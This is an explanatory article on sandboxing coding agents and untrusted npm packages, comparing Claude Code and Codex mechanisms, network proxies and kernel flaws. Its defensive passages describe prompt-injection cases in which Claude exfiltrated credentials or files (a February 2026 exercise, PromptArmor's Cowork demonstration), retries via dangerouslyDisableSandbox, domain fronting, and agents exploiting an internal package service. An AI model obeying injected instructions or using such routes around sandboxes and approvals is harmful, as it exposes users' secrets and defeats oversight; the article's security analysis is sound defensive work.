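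For outside developers, deprecation mainly means that Apple offers no support or guarantees. Quinn wrote in *Restricting child process sandbox* that Apple doesn't support custom sandboxes "at all". In another thread, *sandbox-exec file-write behaves unexpectedly*, he told a user that experimenting with profiles was fine, but added "please don't try to ship a product based on it". Like Ana, that user wanted to run downloaded software more safely.

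App Sandbox doesn't meet this need because it is for developers who confine their own code. The same is true of XPC services, which Quinn recommends for splitting an app into parts with different access. On another forum, the commenter simonw wished for a documented way to limit a program's files, memory and network access, and wondered whether the containers in macOS 26 might become a replacement. Those containers run Linux programs in virtual machines, so they wouldn't confine the Mac's own tools.

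### Writing rules for an undocumented language

Most public knowledge of the profile language comes from people outside Apple. Blazakis counted 59 operations in Mac OS X 10.6.4, and Deaconescu and colleagues found 125 in iOS 9.3. Their tool, SandBlaster, translates Apple's compiled iOS profiles back into readable rules. The size of the policies made this difficult. In iOS 7.1.2, the part of the standard app profile that controls which files an app may read formed a graph with 507 nodes and 1,009 connections.

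Apple offers no guide to Seatbelt's profile language, so Chromium's *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, includes a short one. It also describes the difficulty of writing rules for system libraries whose needs change. Chromium's processes used to start without a sandbox, let Apple's libraries open whatever they needed, and apply the profile afterwards. This rarely broke anything, but nobody knew exactly what the libraries had opened, and the list changed with each macOS update.

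The newer design applies the profile before it loads most of the browser's code, so the profile must list every resource the libraries use. The developers can now review the full list, but the browser can break if Apple changes a library to open something new. kerrnel and rsesek accepted this risk for better security. A company with many testers can find such failures quickly, but Ana may discover one when `npm install` stops working after an update.

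When that happens, the system log is the best place to look. It records the refused operation and the file or service involved, which usually indicates the missing rule. Chromium's guide advises against granting every request in the log. A program may try to use something it doesn't need, in which case it is better to fix the program. With untrusted packages, the refused request may also be the attack itself. A coding agent that reads the log and adds each missing rule would eventually give a malicious package the access that the sandbox had refused.

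An outdated profile fails safely if it contains an operation that the installed version of macOS doesn't recognise. According to North Pole Security, the library then rejects the whole profile and the program doesn't start. Ana would notice this at once, unlike the missing rules of a best-effort Landlock launcher. But a profile that still compiles can become too permissive if a new version of macOS adds abilities to a service the profile permits. Ana therefore has reason to test both that `npm install` works and that the key is still unreadable after each release, such as that of macOS 27, which Eclectic Light Company dates to 14 September 2026.

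## How coding agents combine these mechanisms

So far Ana has had to write her own sandbox commands and profiles. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, generate them for each command, so their users don't need to understand details such as bind mounts. Both companies wanted better security, but they also wanted to reduce permission prompts, because users get tired of approving every command.

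### Approval prompts and what the figures measure

When Anthropic released Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic assumed that developers could judge these requests because they understand shell commands. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users developed approval fatigue within weeks, paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. They approved about 93% of the prompts. The company then added a sandbox in which most commands run without a prompt, and reports that this cut prompts by 84%.

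Both numbers come from Anthropic, and neither measures harm prevented. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the 84% comes from use inside the company. That figure follows largely from the design, since a sandboxed command no longer has to trigger a prompt. The 93% doesn't prove that people were careless, because most commands in ordinary programming are harmless and deserve approval. The number of harmful requests people approved would be a better test, but Anthropic doesn't give it.

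In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch for it to go off track. Anthropic expects such monitoring to become harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups.

### Claude Code runs npm install and npm test

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on with the command `/sandbox`. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes two modes with the same limits. In auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, while in regular mode they still need approval. Suppose Ana chooses auto-allow on her Linux laptop and asks the agent to fix the bug in her project. When the agent runs `npm install`, this happens:

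1. Claude Code, which itself runs outside the sandbox, starts bubblewrap. Programs inside can read almost the whole computer but write only in the project folder.
2. The only way to the internet is a Unix socket that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. A small relay program, socat, passes npm's web traffic into this socket.
3. npm requests the package registry. The proxy hasn't seen this domain before, so Claude Code asks Ana whether to allow it.
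4. Ana agrees, and the proxy forwards the connection. Any install scripts run under the same limits, because they are child processes of the sandboxed command.

npm may also fail to write to its download cache in her home directory. She can move the cache into the project or add its folder to a setting called `allowWrite`.

The relay works because a Unix socket can have a file path, which Bubblewrap can make available inside a network namespace that has no other link to the outside. But other sockets on the laptop have paths too, and some lead to powerful services such as D-Bus or Docker. An optional seccomp filter therefore stops the command from creating any Unix sockets. The filter can't read the path, so a user on Linux can only allow all Unix sockets or none. On a Mac, the settings can permit chosen sockets, but Anthropic warns that permitting Docker's would effectively give the command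 access to the whole machine.

`npm test` then runs without a prompt. If Ana allowed the registry permanently, the tests can reach it too, although they don't need it. Her hand-built setup was stricter because it ran the tests in an empty network namespace. Some tests need different settings. For example, the test runner Jest can use watchman, a file-watching tool that doesn't work in the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests `jest --no-watchman`.

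On a Mac, Claude Code generates a Seatbelt profile with the same rules and runs the command under it. macOS has no network namespaces, so the command can reach the proxy without a relay, and the profile can block every other destination.

### How Codex divides the work on Linux

Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The Linux version has changed a good deal. In November 2025, as Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, reported, Landlock controlled the files and seccomp blocked the network. OpenAI later added bubblewrap, which was at first OpenAI's experimental alternative behind a temporary setting and is now the default. The current division of labour, from OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, looks like this:

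| Mechanism | Its job in Codex |
|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Makes the file system read-only except for chosen folders, hides other processes and removes the network connection |
| seccomp | Filters network-related system calls, after Codex has turned on no_new_privs |
| Landlock | Replaces bubblewrap's file rules only if the user asks for the older method and the policy is simple enough |

Judging by OpenAI's rules for when Landlock may still be used, the company probably made the change because a single layer of Landlock rules can't handle nested exceptions. For example, a Codex policy can make a project writable, close a folder in it, and make a folder inside that one writable again. Bubblewrap handles this by mounting the broad folders first and the narrower ones on top, so Codex uses it for these policies even when the user has asked for Landlock.

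For `npm test`, the resulting command is roughly this:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git \
  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
  --proc /proc \
  (a helper that sets no_new_privs and the seccomp
   filter, then starts npm test)
```

Ana's own bubblewrap command started with an empty file system and added only what the tests needed, whereas Codex starts with the whole file system and makes it read-only. This lets far more programs work without any configuration, but they can still read every file that Ana can, including her SSH key.

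Codex runs bubblewrap from the first `bwrap` on the search path that is outside the current folder. Otherwise, a package could put its own program named `bwrap` in the project, and Codex would run that instead of the sandbox.

The network is off by default, so `npm install` can't download anything and Codex has to ask Ana for approval. She could turn the network on in the settings, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands then get unrestricted access unless she also enables a separate proxy feature. Enabling only the proxy has no effect, because the proxy restricts network access but doesn't grant it. With both on, Codex builds a relay much like Claude Code's. Once the relay is running, the seccomp filter stops the command from creating new Unix sockets.

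The cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase with network access, and the agent then works offline. OpenAI makes any secrets the user has configured available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a package's install script would run while both the secrets and the network are available.

On a Mac, Codex runs each command through `sandbox-exec` with a profile that matches the chosen mode.

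### The defaults side by side

| | Claude Code | Codex on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No, the user turns it on | Yes, in the default mode |
| Reading | The whole computer, except denied folders | Almost anywhere |
| Writing | The current folder and everything in it | The current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`; `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only |
| Network | Only through the proxy, which asks the user about each new domain | Off |
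| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |

Codex recommends a read-only mode for folders that aren't under version control, where a mistaken edit would be harder to undo.

Neither default meets Ana's policy of no access to her credentials. Under both, a script like supplyhub's could read her SSH key, and only the network rules would stop it from sending the key out. Anthropic warns that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access, because a program that can write anywhere can tamper with the system to get network access, and a program with network access can send out whatever it can read.

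An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how much then depends on network restrictions. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model are meant to catch actions the user didn't want, but here the user had supplied the instruction. The company concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft. Under Claude Code's default rules, the agent could read the credentials, but connecting to the unknown server would trigger a permission prompt, leaving the final decision to the deceived employee.

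Ana can close this gap in her settings file:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

In the project's own settings, these lines hide Ana's home directory from sandboxed commands but leave the project readable. If she installed Node.js under her home directory, she has to allow that folder too. Codex's permission profiles can similarly deny reading for exact paths or patterns, which OpenAI recommends for local secrets. A pattern such as `**/*.env` makes the database passwords unreadable, though Ana's tests may need them. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files and blocks them before it starts the command, so it doesn't block files that appear while the command runs.

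### What OpenAI had to build on Windows

Codex could rely on existing mechanisms on Linux and macOS, but Windows offered nothing suitable. Its users had to approve nearly every command, even reads, or let the agent run without restrictions. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why his team rejected three features that looked promising:

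- AppContainer confines apps that know in advance what they need. A coding agent may start any shell, compiler or package manager.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. Codex has to work with the user's real files and tools, and the Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. Codex would have had to mark the project folder as low-trust, and every other low-trust process on the machine could then have written there.

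The team's first version combined smaller parts and needed no administrator rights. Windows identifies users and groups by security identifiers (SIDs), and a program can create a SID that belongs to no real user. Codex created one called sandbox-write and gave it write access to the project folder, except for `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. Windows allows a write under such a token only if both the user and at least one SID on a short list attached to the process have permission. That list held sandbox-write, the current login session and Everyone, the group of all users, so commands could write to any folder writable by Everyone. Codex warns about such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* advises users to tighten the folders' permissions.

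Blocking network access was harder because firewall rules require administrator rights. The first version only set environment variables that directed web traffic to a dead address, and put dummy SSH programs ahead of the real ones in the search path. This kept many ordinary tools off the network, but Wiesen calls it "advisory" because a program can ignore the variables and open its own connection.

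Even with administrator rights, the team struggled to find something a firewall rule could match. Windows can't apply a rule to the SIDs on a restricted token. A rule for `python.exe` would have blocked Python everywhere on the machine, and a rule for Ana's account would have disconnected all her programs. OpenAI therefore created two extra user accounts. Codex runs offline commands under one of them, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account.

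Codex can't directly start a restricted process under one of the new accounts, so a second program, which already runs under that account, starts it. One Windows account also can't normally read another's home folder, which would have kept many of Ana's private files from the agent, much as a separate account would on OpenBSD. But OpenAI wanted the sandbox to read whatever the real user can read, as it does on other systems, so the setup program grants the new accounts access to her home folder.

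### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands that the agent runs, along with their child processes. Much of a session takes place elsewhere, by Anthropic's own account:

| Part of the session | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | In Claude Code's own process, under its permission rules |
| Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set moments | Directly on the laptop |
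| Local tool servers, which give the model extra functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Directly on the laptop |
| Computer use, in which the model operates apps on the screen | On the user's real desktop, with a prompt for each app |
| Excluded commands, such as `docker`, which doesn't work in the sandbox | Directly on the laptop |

The file tools matter most for Ana's key. When the agent opens a file with its own tool instead of `cat`, only Claude Code's rules can block the read, and the kernel would allow it if those rules failed. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in four general-purpose assistants, which enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles untrusted input. Ana can at least cover both the file tool and `cat` with one `Read` rule in the permission settings, because Claude Code also passes those rules to the sandbox.

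Codex applies its sandbox to the agent's file operations and the commands it starts. For tool servers, it relies on approval. It always requests approval before a call labeled destructive, but the label comes from the tool, so a malicious server could omit it.

Both agents can also run a command outside the sandbox. If a sandbox rule makes a command fail, Claude Code prompts the model to analyse the failure, and the model may retry the command with the parameter `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The retry needs approval. Anthropic admits that a persuasive injected prompt or a user approving out of fatigue can lead Claude Code to run something unprotected this way. A malicious package could fail on purpose to trigger the approval request.

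Ana can prevent these retries by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. If she allows them and uses auto mode, a classifier decides most approval requests for her. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. Codex users can also have a model review approval requests, and Codex blocks the action if that model fails or times out. If they set the approval policy to `never`, the agent has to work within the sandbox.

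A more thorough remedy is to put the whole agent in a sandbox. Anthropic publishes the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as a separate package, the sandbox runtime, which can start any program under Seatbelt or bubblewrap. If Ana starts Claude Code through it, the same restrictions also apply to the file tools, hooks and tool servers. She has to give the agent access to its own settings folder, its temporary files and Anthropic's servers. On a Mac, she would presumably have to leave the built-in sandbox off, since Seatbelt sandboxes don't nest.

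Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for unattended agents and recommends running them in the runtime, a container or a virtual machine. In all of these setups, Claude Code still sends what the agent reads, including any passwords, to Anthropic or whichever company hosts the model.

### When the sandbox can't start

If a user turns on the sandbox in Claude Code but bubblewrap isn't installed, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it stop instead. Anthropic intends that setting for companies that require a sandbox, but it also suits anyone who installs unknown packages, for the same reason that a launcher should stop if an old kernel lacks Landlock.

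Ubuntu 24.04 often causes the problem because its AppArmor rules stop bubblewrap from creating user namespaces. Both companies tell users to load an AppArmor profile that permits `bwrap`. OpenAI mentions turning off the restriction for the whole machine only as a last resort. Codex includes its own copy of bubblewrap for systems that lack one, but that copy also needs user namespaces.

Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap can't create a namespace. On the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which can't support bubblewrap, it rejects sandboxed commands. On ordinary Windows, it may switch to the older design if the administrator setup fails, for example because company rules forbid new accounts. The older design still limits file access, but its network protection is only advisory.

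Anthropic's sandbox runtime does not start if its settings file is damaged. If the file is missing, it starts with no network access and very limited write access. This default is safe, but a successful start does not prove that the user's own rules are in force.

Sandboxing is also difficult inside Docker containers, which often block the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this case, which Anthropic recommends only where something else provides the isolation. OpenAI suggests switching off Codex's sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. Code in a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, so OpenAI limits this advice to trusted projects.

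### Files that a trusted program runs later

A sandbox controls which files a program may write, but not what other programs later do with them. Git, for instance, can run scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as when a developer makes a commit. They are stored in `.git/hooks`, inside the project folder. If a package could change a hook from inside the sandbox, Git would run it with Ana's full rights the next time she made a commit in her own terminal. The kernel would allow both steps, since the package may write in the project and Ana may run Git.

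The agents' own settings carry the same risk. A sandboxed command that can change them could add a hook or a tool server, which the agent would start outside the sandbox at the next launch. Both companies therefore protect certain paths inside the writable project.

Codex makes all of `.git` read-only. This rule is simple, but committing writes to that folder, so the agent has to ask before it can commit its work. Among Git's files, Anthropic's runtime blocks writes only to the hooks and configuration file, so the agent can still commit. It also blocks writes to shell startup files and several places where Claude Code looks for commands, agents and tool servers. But Ana has to give Claude Code write access to its own settings folder, and Anthropic tells users to deny the remaining settings paths themselves.

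Protecting a file or folder that doesn't exist yet takes an extra step. Codex at first protected a project's `.codex` settings folder only if it already existed, so a command could create the folder and fill it. Since a March 2026 change to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex on Linux mounts `/dev/null` at the missing path so that a command can't create a folder there.

The operating systems also differ in how well they support such rules. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the runtime's protections also cover a repository that the agent downloads during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the paths to protect only once, at launch. That list reliably covers only the top level of the project. The runtime also searches a few levels down for other repositories, but it can miss some, and it doesn't protect any that are added later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review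 whatever an unattended session created.

A list of protected paths can't include the project's own code, because the agent has to edit `package.json`, the tests and the build scripts. Ana will eventually run them. In *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, Fadilpašić (July 2026) reported that leading agents were vulnerable where a component outside the sandbox trusted what the agent had produced inside it. OpenAI recommends starting from a clean Git state and reviewing the agent's changes as carefully as a colleague's. Ana could also keep running the tests in a sandbox after the agent has finished, instead of returning to her normal terminal.

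### Settings that arrive with a project

A project can also contain dangerous settings before the agent runs its first command. Claude Code displays the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" when a user opens a new project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had answered.

In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's repository to review a change, and the repository contained a Claude Code settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the project, so the hook ran regardless of the answer. A sandbox for shell commands couldn't have helped, because hooks run outside it.

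Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the laptop. Codex also loads a project's configuration only after the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

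If Ana trusts a project, it can also make more of her laptop writable, because Claude Code combines the lists of permitted folders from her settings and the project's. Before she accepts a repository from a stranger, she should open its settings files in a text editor to see what access they would grant.

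## Network access: proxies and lists of allowed domains

A sandbox for `npm install` may need to allow connections to the package registry and nothing else. The kernel can't enforce this because it handles addresses, ports and sockets, not domain names. A Landlock rule allowing port 443 would permit connections to that port on any host, and a rule allowing the registry's IP address could also permit connections to other sites that share it. An egress proxy, a process through which all outgoing traffic must pass, can allow or refuse connections by domain name. The kernel then only has to block every route except the one to the proxy.

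The small open-source tool agent-sandbox offers both kinds of limit. In one mode, the command keeps a network connection but can't use certain ports, such as those for sending email. In another, it has no connection except through Unix sockets to a proxy, which refuses hostnames on a blocklist. A blocklist can't include a server that an attacker has just set up, so untrusted code needs a list of allowed domains instead.

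### One package download on Linux and macOS

Suppose Ana has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and allowed the domain registry.npmjs.org. On Linux, a download then goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code starts npm in a network namespace with no outside connection. It also sets HTTPS_PROXY and similar environment variables, which tell programs where to find a proxy.
2. npm connects to the port given there, on the sandbox's own loopback device. The relay program socat passes the data through a Unix socket to the proxy outside.
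3. npm sends the proxy a short, unencrypted request: `CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443`.
4. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of denied and allowed domains.
5. The proxy looks up the registry's address, connects to it, and from then on copies data in both directions.
6. npm checks the registry's certificate, sets up encryption with the registry and requests the package.

On a Mac, npm connects to the proxy's port directly, without a relay, and Seatbelt refuses its other connections.

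npm never looks up the registry's address itself, so the sandbox can do without DNS. This closes a gap in Ana's Landlock ruleset, which left UDP open for these lookups.

### Programs that ignore the proxy

In the first Codex sandbox on Windows, a program could bypass the proxy environment variables by opening its own connection. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux and macOS, a program that ignores these variables cannot reach the network.

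The same barrier stops some legitimate tools. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host, and no UDP traffic can leave the sandbox. Git can use SSH through the proxy on Linux but not on a Mac, where Anthropic suggests switching to HTTPS. Ana could also run Git's network commands outside the sandbox, but they could then contact any host.

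The error shows which barrier a program hit. If the program tries to connect directly, it gets "Network is unreachable" on Linux or "Operation not permitted" on a Mac, or the name lookup fails. If the proxy refuses a host, the program receives HTTP error 403, and Claude Code adds the hostname to the command's result so that the agent can identify the problem.

Docker's sandboxes for agents, which run in microVMs, avoid part of this problem with a second, transparent proxy. It applies the same list of destinations to connections from programs that aren't set up to use a proxy. The sandbox's DNS service also enforces the list.

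### Who adds a domain to the list

Claude Code's list starts empty, and by default the user decides whether to allow each new domain. In auto mode, the agent instead attaches the hosts it needs to each command, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. The permission lasts only until the command ends, so `npm install` can reach the registry while `npm test` can't reach any hosts. This is closer to Ana's policy than a permanent entry would be. But the agent proposes the hosts, and text planted by an attacker may have influenced its choice, so the protection depends on the classifier detecting this.

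The `strictAllowlist` setting blocks every host that isn't on the allowed list, without prompting for approval. Ana should turn it on before using the mode that skips permission prompts, because otherwise sandboxed commands in that mode can contact any host she hasn't explicitly denied.

The list of allowed domains for commands also doesn't limit WebFetch, the agent's own tool for reading web pages, which runs outside the sandbox. But if Ana permanently allows WebFetch to read a documentation site, Claude Code also opens that site to sandboxed commands, so every package they run can send data to it.

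### Names that lead back to the laptop

Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, it can reach servers that the sandboxed command can't, such as a database on Ana's laptop. The owner of an allowed domain could point the domain at such a server, and the proxy would connect the command to it. Sandlock looks up each name only once, at the start, so later changes have no effect.

Claude Code's proxy checks the result of each lookup instead. It refuses a name that resolves only to the laptop itself or to link-local addresses, a range that includes the service that gives cloud machines information about themselves. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to any address an allowed name resolved to. It still accepts names that resolve to private addresses, because companies use them for internal servers. agent-sandbox refuses private addresses too, which is safer for Ana at home but would cut an office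 worker off from an internal package registry.

### What the proxy can verify when traffic is encrypted

For an HTTPS connection, the proxy reads the hostname and port in the CONNECT request and can see how much data passes. The rest is encrypted, so it can't tell a download from an upload, or which page or package npm requested.

The proxy also has to rely on the hostname the program supplies. It can make sure that it connects to an address belonging to that name, but it can't check that the encrypted request is for the same site. Some hosting services run many websites behind shared machines, which may pass the request on to a site other than the one named in the CONNECT request. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code could use this technique, known as domain fronting, to reach hosts outside the list, and Docker's documentation also mentions it.

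When the proxy leaves the encryption intact, npm checks the registry's certificate itself, so an error in the proxy can't expose Ana's npm token or change a package on its way to her laptop.

### What inspection requires

To read encrypted traffic, a proxy has to pose as the destination. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, describes how Codex can do this:

1. The proxy intercepts the CONNECT request and generates a certificate for the requested domain, signed by its own certificate authority.
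2. The program encrypts its request for the proxy, believing that it is talking to the destination.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, applies its rules, encrypts it again and forwards it.

Programs normally reject a certificate signed by the proxy, because anyone who could forge a certificate they accept could read their traffic. The user therefore has to add the proxy's certificate authority to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.

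On an encrypted connection, the proxy must inspect the traffic to apply rules to individual requests. For example, Codex has a limited mode that blocks POST, PUT and DELETE, the usual web requests for sending or removing data. Even with these blocked, a request to download a page can carry a small amount of data in its web address.

Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental inspection setting that keeps credentials out of the sandbox rather than filtering content. If Ana masks her npm token, sandboxed commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token in requests to the hosts she has chosen. A package that steals the placeholder can't use it outside the sandbox. While the package runs, though, it can still make requests to those hosts with the real token, because the proxy doesn't distinguish between programs in the sandbox. If inspection is off, masking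 fails safely because the server receives the placeholder and rejects it.

The trusted certificate causes problems because programs look for certificate authorities in different places. According to Anthropic's network documentation, Claude Code normally trusts both its own list and the operating system's, but on older versions of Node.js it reads only its own list and a file the user names. In the forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a search of Amazon's cloud documentation failed because the search tool rejected a certificate in the chain, while the agent's ordinary web search worked.

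Inspection also requires trusting the proxy, which handles every password and token in readable form. Anyone who obtained the authority's private key could impersonate any website to the programs that trust that authority.

| Choice | What it can control | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Everything | Downloads fail |
| Checking hostnames | Which domains a program names | Tools that ignore the proxy fail, and any use of an allowed domain gets through |
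| Inspecting content | Individual requests, and which credentials they carry | Some tools reject the certificate, and the proxy can read all secrets |

For a project that uses public packages, checking hostnames is probably enough if Ana keeps her secrets out of the sandbox. Inspecting the traffic makes more sense when commands need valuable credentials or when the list of allowed domains includes a site that accepts uploads.

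### Credentials sent at the user's request

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts after a deceived employee pasted in the instructions. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked once pasted, not how often such tricks succeed in general.

The instruction came from the user, so there was nothing for the model's defences to flag. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Scanning the outgoing data might not have helped either, since the prompt had Claude encode the data first.

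File and network limits could have stopped the theft because they apply no matter who gave the instruction or why. The theft required reading the file and sending its contents. A rule against reading the credentials folder prevents the read, provided it also covers the agent's own file tool. A proxy that refuses unknown domains keeps the contents from being sent, but the list of allowed domains has to be strict, or Claude Code will prompt the deceived employee to approve the domain.

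Even a strict list doesn't help if the data can leave through a domain on it.

### Data that left through an approved domain

That happened in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared, and a proxy limits its outgoing traffic to a list of domains. The list included api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models, because Cowork can't work without it.

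PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* made the problem public in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. The security firm gave Cowork a document containing hidden instructions and an access key for an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a file from the user's folder to that account through the ordinary file storage service at api.anthropic.com, without needing anyone's approval.

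Every limit worked as designed, since Claude was allowed to read the file and the domain was on the list. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a second test PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model that is better at resisting such instructions, to send out customer records. PromptArmor sells protection against AI risks, and its demonstrations did not involve thefts from real users. But Anthropic confirms the flaw, and PromptArmor reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found it in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it there but not fixed it.

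Anthropic couldn't remove its own address from the list, so it added a proxy that inspects traffic to that address. Each Cowork virtual machine receives a token for its session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so requests with an attacker's key no longer get through. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program, whereas the session's token can be identified inside the virtual machine. However, code that gained administrator privileges there might be able to interfere with the proxy's security check.

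### An allowed domain grants every function reachable through it

Anthropic now treats each entry in its list of allowed domains as permission to do everything that anyone can do through that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a set of destinations that Claude could safely contact. Allowing api.anthropic.com had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account, not just the user's.

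Ana's list has the same weakness. The package registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, so code that is allowed to download packages may also be able to publish them. GitHub is even riskier because anyone can create an account and store data there. Anthropic and Docker warn that allowing all of github.com can let data out of the sandbox.

Before adding a domain, Ana should consider whether a stranger could receive data through it. If so, she can look for a narrower service. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Code's web version sends all Git traffic through a proxy. Git has only a limited credential inside the sandbox, and the proxy checks details such as the branch before attaching the real GitHub token. Such a proxy can let the agent upload its work to one branch without letting it delete the others.

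A company can run an internal mirror, a server that fetches packages from the public registry and passes them on. The sandbox then needs access only to the mirror, which can refuse uploads. But any service the sandbox can reach is also part of the attack surface. OpenAI's July 2026 incident began, according to its technical report, when agents exploited a flaw in the internal package service that their test environment was allowed to reach.

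### When the proxy is the weak part

Anthropic found that widely used components such as gVisor and seccomp had been dependable across its products, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives another example, a bug in the sandbox runtime behind Claude Code. An empty list of allowed domains was the strictest network policy, but the runtime didn't properly enforce it, so commands might have been able to reach the internet. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

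Companies that need to inspect traffic can replace Claude Code's proxy with their own, but they take on the same risk. Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses no longer apply to traffic that goes through the replacement.

Ana can test her own setup by asking the agent to run two commands with a domain that isn't on her list:

```
curl https://example.com
curl --noproxy '*' https://example.com
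```

The first command goes through the proxy and tests the list of allowed domains. The second makes `curl` ignore the proxy variables, so it tests whether the kernel blocks every other route. Both should fail, as long as she refuses any request to allow the domain or to retry the command outside the sandbox.

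## When the shared kernel is the weak point

Every sandbox Ana has used so far runs her packages on the laptop's own kernel. Namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock all depend on that kernel, so a single flaw in it can defeat all three. gVisor and microVMs put another layer of software between the packages and that kernel.

### How one flaw defeats every limit

The kernel keeps a record of each process in its own memory, through which it finds the process's limits: its user ID, capabilities, namespaces, seccomp filters and Landlock rules. Programs can't normally change this memory, but a flaw may let one make the kernel write a few bytes in the wrong place. A malicious package that can alter its own process's record this way may become root on the host and leave its namespaces. No other part of the system checks whether the change was legitimate.

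Some flaws get around a limit without changing the record. The kernel keeps recently used file contents in memory, in a page cache that all processes share. Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* describes a 2026 flaw that let an ordinary user alter the cached copy of almost any readable file. In Ana's bubblewrap sandbox, the programs under `/usr` are read-only, but that protection only refuses write requests. It doesn't stop a flaw that changes the cached copy without a permitted write. Programs outside the sandbox could then run the altered version.

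Red Hat tested the flaw on OpenShift, its container platform, and concluded that the default controls probably wouldn't stop it. The post also recommends two of Red Hat's security products. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* reports four serious flaws with a similar pattern in about 14 days.

### Flaws that a filter can put out of reach

A seccomp filter acts before the kernel runs the code for a system call, so it can prevent an attack on that code. Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* recommends filters for this reason, but argues that no container control can restore isolation once an attacker controls the kernel. Edera sells a product that isolates containers from one another.

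Two flaws from 2026 show how much a sandbox's protection depends on which calls its filter blocks. XBOW, a company whose AI system searches for vulnerabilities, found one in SMC-D, a networking feature written for IBM mainframes. Ordinary PCs couldn't run this code until kernel developers restructured it, so few people had examined it. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, an attacker needs administrator powers over the whole system's network, which many privileged containers have. Ana's tests run without capabilities, so they couldn't use the flaw. A filter that allowed only local Unix sockets should also block access to the code, because a program reaches it by opening a network connection.

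The other flaw, CVE-2026-80521, is in the code for Unix sockets, which that filter would allow. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that it lets an attacker escape from a container and become root on the host. Claude Code's optional filter blocks the creation of new Unix sockets, which could help here if it covers every system call that creates them.

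Ana can't predict where the next flaw will be, so her filter helps most if it blocks everything her tests don't use. That includes creating further user namespaces, which Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* also criticises for adding attack surface. Some flaws, such as GhostLock, will remain reachable whatever she blocks.

### Counting kernel vulnerabilities in 2026

Cybernews reported around 1 October that the security firm Depthfirst had counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known vulnerability.

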